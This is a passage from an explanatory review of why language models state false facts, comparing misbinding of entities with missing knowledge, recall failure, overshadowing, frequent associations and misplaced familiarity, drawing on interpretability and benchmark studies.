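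Geva and colleagues also converted the stream at the name into the 50 words it most strongly favoured. In the upper layers, almost half of these words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the entity. The list for Iron Man included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The model therefore retrieves much more than the question requires. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that, up to the intermediate layers, an element's group in the periodic table was as easy to read from the model's activations when the prompt was about its atomic number as when it was about its group. In later layers the unrequested information faded.

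Some of what the model retrieves may belong to another entity. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contained "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". This is a single example, and a word can rank highly just because it is loosely associated with the subject. Geva and colleagues also analysed only questions that the models answered correctly, so we can't tell from their results how often models give a word that belongs to another entity as the answer.

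### Later corrections

Recent work supports this outline. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two sites in four models, some of which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The sites were the early-to-middle layers at the last token of the name and the upper layers at the answer. The components involved differ somewhat between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, early attention contributes more than the MLPs at the name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also found that early attention contributes in Qwen, but less than the MLPs.

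More importantly, a fact doesn't seem to have a single location. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the layers that must process a name before the model can answer. For a question about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they passed Merkel's name through a few chosen layers and, at the skipped layers, substituted activations from the same question about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.

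On average, the name needed no more processing after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. For about 80% of facts, Hochman and colleagues also found a different set of layers that worked, usually deeper, though they caution that the model may not normally use it.

If this is right, a misbinding of stored facts is unlikely to be a single wrong entry, because several layers contribute to each fact. Any of them could add an attribute of a similar entity, but the others could outweigh it. Hochman and colleagues tried to recover the entity's full name from the intermediate activations, and succeeded for only 13% of facts in Llama and 9% in Qwen. The model may often retrieve an attribute without first determining exactly which entity the name refers to, although their method could also have missed a representation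 of the entity's identity.

Some questions, such as who leads a country, have different answers at different times. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that, in four open models, a year in the prompt changes the representation of the entity's name and also acts directly on the last position. If both routes failed, the model might name a former leader. That answer would be wrong for the year, but it would still be a fact about the same country.

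### A small memory worked by hand

Researchers often describe an MLP's weights as an associative memory, which stores *values* under *keys*. Here the key is a vector for the name and the value is a vector for the attribute. In the version that Teuvo Kohonen defined in 1972, according to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026), the memory is just a sum of products of values and keys. With a weight *w* for each fact, a memory of two facts is

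M = w₁v₁k₁ᵀ + w₂v₂k₂ᵀ

To recall the first fact, we multiply the memory by the first key:

Mk₁ = w₁v₁(k₁ᵀk₁) + w₂v₂(k₂ᵀk₁)

*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) calls the first part signal and the second part noise. The noise depends on k₂ᵀk₁, the overlap between the two keys.

Suppose that two invented chemists have similar names. Ann Moss was born in Lyon and Ann Ross in Paris. Their keys have length 1 and overlap by 0.6, as (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) do. The vectors for Lyon and Paris also have length 1 and don't overlap at all. If both facts have weight 1, a question about Moss returns

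1 × Lyon + 0.6 × Paris

so the memory gives the right answer. Now suppose that Ross is more famous and the training text repeats her birthplace more often, which gives that fact a weight of 3. The same question returns

1 × Lyon + 1.8 × Paris

and the memory says that Moss was born in Paris. Changing the overlap shows that fame wasn't enough by itself:

| Overlap of the keys | Weight of Ross's fact | Score for Lyon | Score for Paris | Answer about Moss |
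|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Lyon |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 | Paris |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | Lyon |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Lyon |

Paris gets the higher score when the weight times the overlap is greater than 1. This can't happen with two equally frequent facts, because different keys of length 1 always overlap by less than 1. It also can't happen if the keys don't overlap, however famous Ross is. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) cites theoretical work on trained memories in which interference also depends on both frequency and overlap.

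A binding account and a frequency account can therefore predict the same error. In this memory, the same sum fits both the description that the model confused Moss with Ross and the description that a common fact overshadowed a rare one. The direction of the error doesn't help to choose between them, because a question about Ross returns 3 × Paris + 0.6 × Lyon, so Moss's birthplace is never the answer for Ross. Comparing similar and dissimilar names of equal fame would help, because if frequency were the whole explanation, a famous chemist with a very different name would cause just as many errors.

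Interference can also look like a sensible guess. Suppose two other chemists were born in Paris, each with a weight of 1 and a key that overlaps with Moss's by 0.6. Together they give Paris a score of 1.2, and the memory again returns "Paris", even though nobody in this example is famous. The answer reflects what is typical of people with similar keys, rather than a fact about any one person.

### How a model could avoid the interference

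Real models aren't linear, which can protect them from this kind of mixing. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) notes that transformers apply a selection function to the match between query and key, and that a sharper function reduces interference. For example, if the memory cubed each match before using it, the overlap of 0.6 would shrink to about 0.22. Even with a weight of 3, Paris would score only about 0.65, so the memory would return Lyon.

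Training can also compensate for overlap. The memory above stores Lyon under Moss's key, (1, 0). A trained memory could instead store it under (1, −0.75), which gives 1 when multiplied by Moss's key and 0 when multiplied by Ross's. If it also stored Paris under (0, 1.25), it would answer both questions perfectly despite the overlap.

This only works in general while there are no more keys than dimensions. A model that stores more facts than that must have some overlap between keys, which may cause some interference but also increases capacity. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) cites a result that random, overlapping keys let a network store almost as many facts as it has parameters, while keys without any overlap fall short of the best possible capacity.

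The weights also might not work like this kind of memory. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose that the vector for an entity is a sum of vectors for its attributes, and that the MLP only selects the one needed to answer the question. They trained small transformers on invented facts, froze the MLP, and gave the entities new vectors that encoded new facts. The MLP selected the right attributes without further training, so it couldn't have been storing the facts.

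On this account, entities overlap because they share attributes, and the shared part is correct for both. A faulty selector would confuse Moss's birthplace with her workplace, not with Ross's birthplace. Ravfogel and colleagues have only preliminary results for large pretrained models, so it's unclear how much of those models' knowledge works this way.

### Similar names in real models

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured how much keys overlap in models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. They used 128 facts that all the models recalled correctly and took each key from the last token of the entity's name. Their measure adjusts for directions that are common in ordinary text and runs from about 0 for unrelated keys to 1 for identical ones. Most pairs were near 0, and larger models had less overlap.

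A few pairs had almost identical keys in the first layer. The overlap between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was 0.98 in GPT-2 Small and 1.00 in GPT-J. According to Hu and colleagues, editing that layer to make Mayakovsky's native language French also makes the model give French as Bukovsky's. They suggest that the keys overlap because the facts are closely related, as both men were native Russian speakers.

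Spelling is a more likely explanation. In GPT-J, the first MLP processes the last token before attention has added anything from the rest of the name, so two names that end in the same token have identical keys. All the GPT-J pairs with an overlap of 1.00 have the same ending, such as Trabaud and Rambaud, or Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. The next highest overlap was 0.13.

Complete overlap in one layer does not always cause an error. The two operating systems, for example, come from different companies, and GPT-J attributes each to the right one. Later layers have access to the whole name and can distinguish the two.

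Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues observed this kind of separation directly in *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025). At the input to Llama-2 7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed, but by layer 8 they formed separate clusters. The clustering of ambiguous names by entity improved from 0.38 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sakata and colleagues then tested whether better separation helps a model to identify an entity. They inserted the activations for a name into a prompt and asked Llama-2 13B which of two entities, such as San Diego or San Francisco, the name referred to. The model was right about 74% of the time at best, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy rose with separation, but the correlation was only 0.18. The researchers didn't ask the model for the entities' attributes, so the test can't show whether it swaps attributes between poorly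 separated entities.

The evidence is clearer that training can spread an attribute from one entity to others. When *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* fine-tuned GPT-J on one new fact at a time, the model always learned the fact but then got nearly 90% of prompts about similar entities wrong. After a more targeted edit, it got far fewer of them wrong. Fine-tuning on one fact is an extreme case, because in ordinary training the model keeps seeing text about the other entities, which can correct these errors.

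### The reversal curse as a binding problem

Wang and Sun give the most developed argument for a binding failure in stored facts. They use it to explain the reversal curse, in which a model learns that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone but fails to name Mary Stone's husband. They propose two causes. *Inconsistency* is a mismatch between the model's representation of Mary Stone as the subject of a question, in its lower layers, and its representation of her as an answer, in its upper layers. *Entanglement* means that the model can't update its stored information about one entity without also changing its information about others.

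Entanglement follows from how gradient descent updates an MLP. Let *a* and *b* be the model's representations of two entities, and let α and β be the hidden activations that produce them. If L is the training loss and η the step size, one training step changes *a* by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the change that improves the model's predictions about *a*. The second is a share of the change meant for *b*, and its size depends on the overlap αᵀβ. If both activation vectors have length 1 and overlap by 0.6, *a* receives its own update plus 60% of the one for *b*. The hand-worked memory has the same kind of overlap, but here it acts during training. The second term remains even when the training step doesn't involve *a*, so a sentence about Mary Stokes could shift the model's representation of Mary Stone.

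To test these ideas, Wang and Sun trained transformers from scratch on invented facts. In the abstract version, each entity had its own vector and no name. The models learned to reverse facts well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a model would score 1 if it always ranked that answer first and 0.5 if it always ranked it second.

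The researchers then gave each entity a name of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Standard transformers of every depth reversed none of the held-out facts. The architecture can therefore learn reversal in principle, but the difficulty arises when the model has to read and produce names.

### Partial remedies

To reduce inconsistency, Wang and Sun trained models to predict the internal representation of the answer instead of its name. The smallest model scored 0.86, but the deepest scored 0.23. Entanglement would explain this decline, because the distortions accumulate from layer to layer. Performance also fell as more entities shared each part of a name. With 20 entities per part, some of the deeper models scored close to zero. This second decline is the study's best evidence that similar names interfere with one another.

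If entanglement is the problem, giving the entities more separate activations should help. Making the layers wider helped slightly. A *memory layer*, which has very many hidden units but activates only a few for each name, helped much more, even though it had about as many parameters as the wider layers. However, a memory layer didn't help a standard transformer that still predicted names, presumably because the inconsistency remained.

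Wang and Sun acknowledge that both remedies rely on knowledge of the task. They had to know where in the network the representations of entities form, and the memory layer works because each entity has exactly one name. If entities had several names, the layer would hinder the model.

Real entities often have several names, and some evidence suggests that models connect these names poorly. Sakata and colleagues asked Llama-2 7B when organisations were founded and where their headquarters were, using different names for each organisation. On average, 71% of the answers matched the most common answer for that organisation when the names were similar, but only 39% did when the names were very different. We would expect this if the model connected the names poorly, though it may also have learned less about an organisation under its rarer names.

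### Does the reversal curse show misbinding?

The reversal curse has a simpler explanation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that when a model learns to predict the next word of "A is B", training directly reinforces the step from A to B. Training doesn't directly reinforce the reverse step, so the model could fail at it without confusing one entity with another.

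In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid parts of each training sentence and had models fill them in. On three sets of facts, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to between 17% and 100%. Accuracy fell back to 0% when they never hid the entity that the reversed questions ask for, so the models needed practice in predicting that entity.

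They also checked whether the successful models had combined the two directions into one fact. The activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. In the models that write from left to right, a linear probe couldn't distinguish steps between a fact and its reverse from steps between unrelated facts. The models seem to have stored the two directions separately, although a nonlinear link between them is still possible. A model can thus overcome the reversal curse without the unified concepts that Wang and Sun consider missing.

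Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, improved reversal without changing the architecture or the training method. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples, plus statements such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". The model's accuracy on questions like "Who is Bob's wife?" rose from zero to about 50%. The added statements never mention Bob and Alice together, but they give the model practice in producing "Alice" after a question about a wife, which fits the simpler explanation.

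Names still affected accuracy in their experiments, which was nearly 100% when each name was a single token and about 10% when it was three tokens long. This is compatible with Wang and Sun's view that the problem is in mapping names to entities. But the one-token names were numbers, such as "34", so length wasn't the only difference.

Even if Wang and Sun are right about the cause, the reversal curse is a failure to generalise. Their models were small, and they measured how highly the models ranked the right answer, not which entity's attribute a model gave when it was wrong.

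Their set-up would make this easy to check. Ten entities share each part of a name, so every entity has a part in common with 18 others, out of tens of thousands. If the models chose wrong answers at random, fewer than 0.1% of those answers would belong to one of the 18. A much higher rate would show that similar names lead models to give one entity's attributes to another.

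## What else could explain a false fact?

Besides misbinding, a false answer can come from missing knowledge, failed recall, a more common fact or association that suppresses the right one, or misplaced familiarity with a name. A single error can have several of these causes.

### Missing knowledge

If a model never learned a chemist's birthplace, it can only guess or decline. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary training leads to some false answers even if the training text contains no errors.

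They compare generating statements with the easier task of sorting them into true and false. They mix true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and label a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that gives many false statements a high probability will mislabel them, and will also generate them. Apart from small corrections, its error rate in generating statements is at least twice its error rate in sorting them.

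Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. For these, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that contain the only mention of a fact, and w is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies, and pretraining tends to keep it small. Suppose a billion examples state birthdays, and 20% of them contain the only mention of someone's birthday. The two middle terms come to about 1%, so if δ is close to zero, the model should get at least 19% of birthday questions wrong.

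The number of facts that the text mentions only once indicates how many it never mentions. This reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample occur only once, about a fifth of the birthdays that people ask about next will be missing from the sample, and the model will have nothing to retrieve for those.

The bound applies to models straight after pretraining. Developers could then train a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". If each wrong answer instead lost nine points, guessing would improve the average score only above 90% confidence.

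Scoring explains why a model answers at all, but not why it gives a particular wrong answer. Repeating the question can help explain that. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A model that had confused Kalai with someone else should tend to give that person's birthday each time. Consistent answers are weaker evidence of misbinding when there are few plausible answers, because a model can make the same sensible guess every time.

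### Recall failure

A model may also fail to retrieve a fact that it has learned. Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, to distinguish these failures from missing knowledge. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. They tested 13 models and graded more than 4 million answers.

One of the facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model has encoded this, the researchers give it the Wikipedia article up to the name of the club. In one test it completes the sentence, and in another it answers a question about it. To test whether the model *knows* the fact, they ask four questions without the article. Two ask where Oasis first played, and two ask which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model passes a test or question if more than half its gradable answers are right. It counts as having encoded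 the fact if it passes either test with the article, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions without the article.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without *thinking* (writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer), they failed to recall 25% to 33%. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters reduced the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known from 85% to 23%, but recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

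The definitions could account for part of the gap between encoding and recall. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time but all four only 66% of the time, even though the questions were equally hard.

The effect of thinking is better evidence that the encoding test detects real knowledge. With thinking, models designed for it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model reach what it has already stored. The facts involve a single step, so there is little to deduce.

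Failures were most common for rare facts and reverse questions. GPT-5 had encoded nearly as many facts from unpopular Wikipedia pages as from popular ones (91% against 98%), but it directly recalled only 53% of the encoded unpopular facts, against 78% of the popular ones. On reverse questions, it did worse than on direct questions when it had to produce the answer (74% against 83%), but better when it could choose from a list (91% against 86%).

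These results weaken the missing-knowledge account for the facts in the benchmark. They are weaker evidence about facts from sources other than Wikipedia, since developers are likely to give Wikipedia a prominent place in training. They also don't rule out misbinding, because misbinding a stored fact is a kind of recall failure. Calderon and colleagues graded answers only as right or wrong, so the grades don't show whose attribute a model gave instead.

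Giving a model a list of options could help distinguish a misbinding from a simpler failure to find the answer. Suppose a model names the wrong band for the Boardwalk, and is then given a list that includes both that band and the right answer, Oasis. If it just couldn't find the right name, it should now choose Oasis. If it has a strong false link between the club and the other band, it should often choose that band again. GPT-5's good results with lists aren't a direct test of this, because Calderon and colleagues had a language model write plausible wrong options, which may not have included GPT-5's own earlier mistakes.

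### Overshadowing

A frequent association can suppress a rarer one even when the model has learned both. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, describe two sets of statements that share most of their words but have different answers. If one set is much more common in training, the model may give the common set's answer to prompts from the rarer set. For example, a Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, as a famous African researcher in machine learning, apparently because "machine learning" outweighed "African".

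To measure the effect, they trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, which removed any influence from earlier knowledge. They divided the rate at which a model gave the common answer to rare prompts by the rate at which it gave that answer to common prompts, where it was correct. This relative error rate followed

R = α log(P / P₀)

where P is the ratio of common to rare examples, which ranged from 2:1 to 100:1, and α and P₀ are constants. Each doubling of the ratio therefore adds the same amount to the error rate. Relative length and model size followed the same kind of law. *Relative length* is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it. If a single token out of seven sets a prompt apart, the relative length is 7.

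Zhang and colleagues also fitted the law to the random sequences and used it to predict error rates for models that they fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary language. The predictions were off by 8% of the actual rate on average, or about 4 percentage points for an actual rate of 50%.

Some of their examples from large models look like misbindings. When asked who wrote a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", DeepSeek-V3 answered "Kaplan", the author of a better-known paper on scaling laws with a similar title. Similarity and frequency can produce this error together, as in the hand-worked memory of the two chemists.

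Deleting the distinguishing words from the title would help separate the two explanations. If the common pattern has overshadowed the rest of the title, the model should also answer "Kaplan" when asked about an unnamed paper on scaling laws. If the model has confused two particular titles, the answer should depend on the words that make them similar, and a different title on the same subject should produce "Kaplan" less often.

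Zhang and colleagues use a version of this test to correct errors. They hide part of the prompt, see which answers the model favours without it, and subtract that preference:

log p(answer) = log p(answer given the full prompt) − log p(answer given the shortened prompt)

This raises the score of answers that depend on the hidden words. On questions about time, it increased Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy from 41% to 65%, so the model had often retained enough information to answer correctly. Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy slightly, to 40%, though it improved the model's results on several other tasks.

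### What overshadowing looks like inside a model

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, tracked the effect while training four Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on random sequences like those of Zhang and colleagues. The relative error rate often rose to nearly 100% early in training and later fell to zero. At first, most of the prediction error came from the common examples, so training concentrated on those. Once the model had learned them, the rare examples made up more of the remaining error, and training began to correct the errors on them.

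In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, larger models started making these errors earlier but also recovered faster, which qualifies the claim by Zhang and colleagues that larger models overshadow more. More varied training data slowed recovery, because the model had more rare cases to learn. Huang and colleagues suggest that large models trained on trillions of tokens may never finish correcting the rare cases, but did not test this.

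They also traced the effect to attention. In their prompts, only one of the five tokens distinguished a rare case from a common one. As the error rate fell, some attention heads began to give this token more than a fifth of their attention, and some of these heads stopped doing so when the error rate rose. In one model, a head in layer 5 passed information about the token to the next MLP, and the right answer's score overtook the common answer's at that layer.

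If overshadowing works like this, the model errs because it largely ignores the word that would identify the right case, and it doesn't need to mistake that case for another particular one. The design of the experiments supports this reading. Many different tokens led to the same common answer, so a wrong answer followed the general pattern and couldn't be traced to any one of the common cases. In a misbinding, by contrast, the model should use the name but connect it to the wrong entity.

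Huang and colleagues then removed attention heads and other connections that contributed little to distinguishing the cases, which restored the right answer in a fine-tuned model. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because they chose how much to remove by finding the setting that most favoured the right answer, so some success was likely.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports an error about a person that the same process might have caused. A model was asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020, and it answered "Association for Computing Machinery" instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The wrong answer appears alongside "computer scientist" much more often than the right one does. The association has many members, so we have no reason to suppose that the model confused Adve with one of them. If the model gives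 the same answer for other computer scientists, Adve's profession probably led it to that answer.

### Frequent associations between fragments

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer a more general account in which fragments of a prompt compete to determine the answer. They call these fragments subsequences. A subsequence keeps the order of the tokens but can skip some, so "singer … New York" is a subsequence of "The successful singer was born in New York". They measure how strongly a subsequence *s* promotes an output *o* by

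Ψ(o, s) = log [ p(o given s) / p(o) ]

The association between a subsequence and an output is zero if the subsequence makes no difference and positive if it makes the output more likely. If the subsequences act independently, how likely the model is to give an answer depends on the sum of their associations with that answer. A false answer is then more likely than the true one when its associations add up to more.

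In one example, the model Olmo-7B had to complete a passage about a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". It favoured Elton John, who wasn't born there, over Elvis Crespo, who was. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made Elton John even more likely, because he wrote songs for the film. The sentence is no evidence that he is the singer, but it contains words that often occur near his name.

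Sun and colleagues look for the fragments responsible for an error by replacing random parts of the prompt to make many variants, then finding the tokens that best predict the false output. They then put those tokens into new text and check whether the error returns. Their fragments, at half the length of the original prompt, reproduced the false output 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 19.8% for the best alternative method.

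They also searched Olmo's training data. False outputs that often occurred in the same documents as their fragments were also easier to reproduce (correlation 0.72). This is good evidence that these errors reflect frequencies in the training text. The account works less well for biographies, which are closest to the stored facts at issue here. There, the fragments reproduced the error only 29% of the time in Llama and 17% in Olmo.

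The theory is so broad that it can include misbinding. When given a link to one paper, GPT-4o once described another, the well-known paper that introduced the Adam optimiser. Fragments of the link, including the digits "141", could make the model output "Adam" even when random text surrounded them. This error could be described as a frequent association between digits and a title, or as a confusion between two papers with similar numbers.

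The prompt fragments that trigger an error may help to determine whether it is a misbinding. If an error about a chemist returns whenever a prompt contains part of a surname that the chemist shares with a colleague, the model may have confused the two names. If the words "chemist" and "prize" are enough to trigger the error, it can be explained without any confusion between particular people. A further test would replace the surname fragment with part of another colleague's name. If the error is a misbinding, the answer should change to an attribute of that colleague.

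### Misplaced familiarity

A model may have enough information to recognise a name but not to answer the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for internal signals of recognition in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

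Some features at the last token of a name responded almost only to known entities, and others almost only to unknown ones. One feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another for the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that showed this pattern for all four kinds of entity were mostly in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features to see whether they affected the answers. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made the model decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made the model decline far fewer. Strengthening the known-entity feature had a smaller effect on average, but it could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player.

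The recognition features influence how the model retrieves an attribute as well as whether it answers. The attention heads that fetch attributes attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced that attention even for known names.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has similar signals, which Lindsey and colleagues used to explain the false answer about Karpathy's paper. Claude declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When researchers then activated signals of familiarity, it began to make up an answer, according to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*.

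A model can recognise an entity and still get facts about it wrong. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested four Polish models on well-known, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Measurements of how widely the models' activations were spread distinguished well-known from invented entities almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. For well-known entities, however, these measurements were no better than the model's uncertainty about its first token at predicting whether an answer was right. Ferrando and colleagues did find a separate feature connected with uncertainty. Given one right and one wrong answer, it could identify the wrong one about 73% of the time.

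Familiarity followed by a guess is enough to explain an error like the Karpathy answer if the model hasn't encoded the right attribute. But if the model has encoded it, answering was reasonable, and familiarity doesn't explain why the model gave the wrong attribute.

Internal features might eventually help explain that choice. According to *HalluSAE* (2026), some features are active mainly when a model replaces one entity with another, and others when it gives a wrong number. But that replacement can result from a guess or a frequent association rather than a binding failure.

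### Predictions of each account

The table below shows what each account predicts for stored facts. "Load" means the number of facts a model must give in one answer. Most of the predictions follow from the proposed mechanisms and still need direct tests.

The evidence on rephrasing is mixed. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions close to Wikipedia's wording and more natural ones in any of 104 comparisons. But they compared overall performance, so some facts could have become easier and others harder. Extra reasoning clearly helps with recall failures, but it can also help with a misbinding if the model brings up other facts about the right entity. An improvement after reasoning is therefore stronger evidence against missing knowledge than for any of the other explanations.

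| Account | Higher load | Similar entities | Frequency | Rephrasing | Extra reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbinding | More swaps among the entities in the answer | More borrowing from entities with similar names or representations | Swaps possible even between equally common facts | Helps if it makes the two entities easier to tell apart | Helps if it brings up other facts about the right entity |
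| Missing knowledge | Little change in the error rate per fact | Guesses typical of the kind of entity | Most errors on facts that are rare or absent in training | May change the guess but rarely corrects it | Little help unless the answer can be inferred |
| Recall failure | No clear prediction | No particular entity favoured | More failures on rare facts, even encoded ones | Little effect, but restoring the original context or direction helps | Often recovers the fact |
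| Overshadowing | More errors if added text outweighs the distinguishing words | More errors when prompts share most of their words | Errors run from the rare answer to the common one | Helps if it gives the distinguishing words more weight | Mixed results |
| Frequent associations | Depends on which words the longer request adds | More errors when names share fragments | False answers follow frequencies in the training text | Helps if it removes the fragments that trigger the error | May weaken the false association or strengthen it |
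| Misplaced familiarity | Little change | More errors on unknown names that resemble known ones | Most errors on well-known names with little-known facts | Little effect while the name stays the same | May lead the model to decline |

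## How large a share of false facts is borrowed from another entity?

Nobody seems to have measured this share for facts in general. Researchers would have to collect false answers to a broad range of questions, check whether each is true of some other specified entity, and subtract the matches that guessing would produce. The nearest study collects and checks false answers on a single topic, but doesn't subtract the matches due to guessing.

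### Medicaid limits from the wrong state

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, has different income limits in each state. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Jiayu Feng (2026; not the Feng who studied binding IDs) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three of these limits in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, which made 153 questions. The models had no search tools and answered without written reasoning. Only the state changed between questions about the same limit, so Feng could compare each wrong answer with the correct answers for all the other states.

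Feng asked every question twice and counted a wrong number as an error only if the model gave it both times. GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current limit in 25 of 62 such errors (40%), and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 10 of 51 (20%). For example, GPT gave New York's limit for infants, 405% of the federal poverty level, as New Mexico's.

The number of borrowed answers depends heavily on which other explanations Feng ruled out first. For example, when asked about parents in Oklahoma, Claude answered 41%. That is Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's limit in 2018, so Feng classified the answer as outdated. If every match with another state counted, GPT would have 47 borrowed answers and Claude 37. The strictest check excluded any number that appeared in the state's own rows of the official data book, which left GPT with 15 and Claude with 8.

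Even the strict counts include coincidences. The 51 jurisdictions share only 30 to 36 different values for each limit, so a plausible guess will often match some state's value. If a model confused two facts it had learned, limits it gave correctly for one state should also turn up as its answers for other states. Feng tested this and found no significant effect for either model, but only 35 limits were unique to one state, so an effect could easily have gone undetected.

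In a follow-up, *GT-FENG* (2026), Feng keeps every record that matches a wrong answer instead of choosing one, and corrects the match rate against a baseline. The follow-up also extends the method to unemployment insurance and French tax law. In all these areas, official tables list every possible source of a wrong answer, which is rarely true of facts about people.

### What error labels record

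Many datasets sort false statements by type, and some types sound like misbinding. In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B about 2,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database. They labelled 34% of the false answers "entity confusion", which includes confusing related entities with similar names. Another 28% were substituted dates, 24% distorted values, and the remaining 14% included inventions with no clear source.

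The 34% is the closest thing to a general figure, but it isn't a rate of misbinding. Shen and colleagues give no guessing baseline, and their other categories also include binding errors. For example, one of their substituted dates is a person's date of death given as the date of birth, which keeps the right person but confuses two relations.

Most labels give even less information about where an answer came from, because annotators compare it only with the correct one. *C-FAITH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 60,702 Chinese test items, defines an attribute error as incorrect content in the description of an object, such as its composition or function, and an entity error as a false entity that contradicts world knowledge. If a model describes a copper statue as bronze, that is an attribute error whether the model confused the statue with another one or just guessed a common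 material. The labels also describe the kind of error each question was designed to provoke, so they don't classify a model's actual mistakes by cause.

Other definitions have the same gap. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic dataset, an entity error is any incorrect person, country or other named entity given in place of the verified answer. One mistake can also fit two categories. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) points out that replacing an entity may also make a claim unsupported.

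Errors about facts in the prompt are also hard to label because a guess can look like a binding failure. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) reports that in 29.9% of errors on questions about a passage, the model chose the wrong entity of the right type, such as "2017" instead of "2019". A model that recognized only that the question asked for a year could make the same error by picking one from the passage at random.

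In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to describing the source of an error. They audited 500 false answers that models had given a probability of at least 95%. They classed 44.2% as topical neighbours of the right answer, 31.8% as typical answers, 14.6% as contemporaries or peers, and 9.4% as other errors.

Their examples show why these categories can't be added up into a rate of borrowed answers. Asked who wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, one model named Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré. Fleming wrote other spy novels, so his name would be the correct answer for those books. Asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1968, a model named Yukio Mishima instead of Yasunari Kawabata. Mishima never won the prize, so the answer is wrong for every year.

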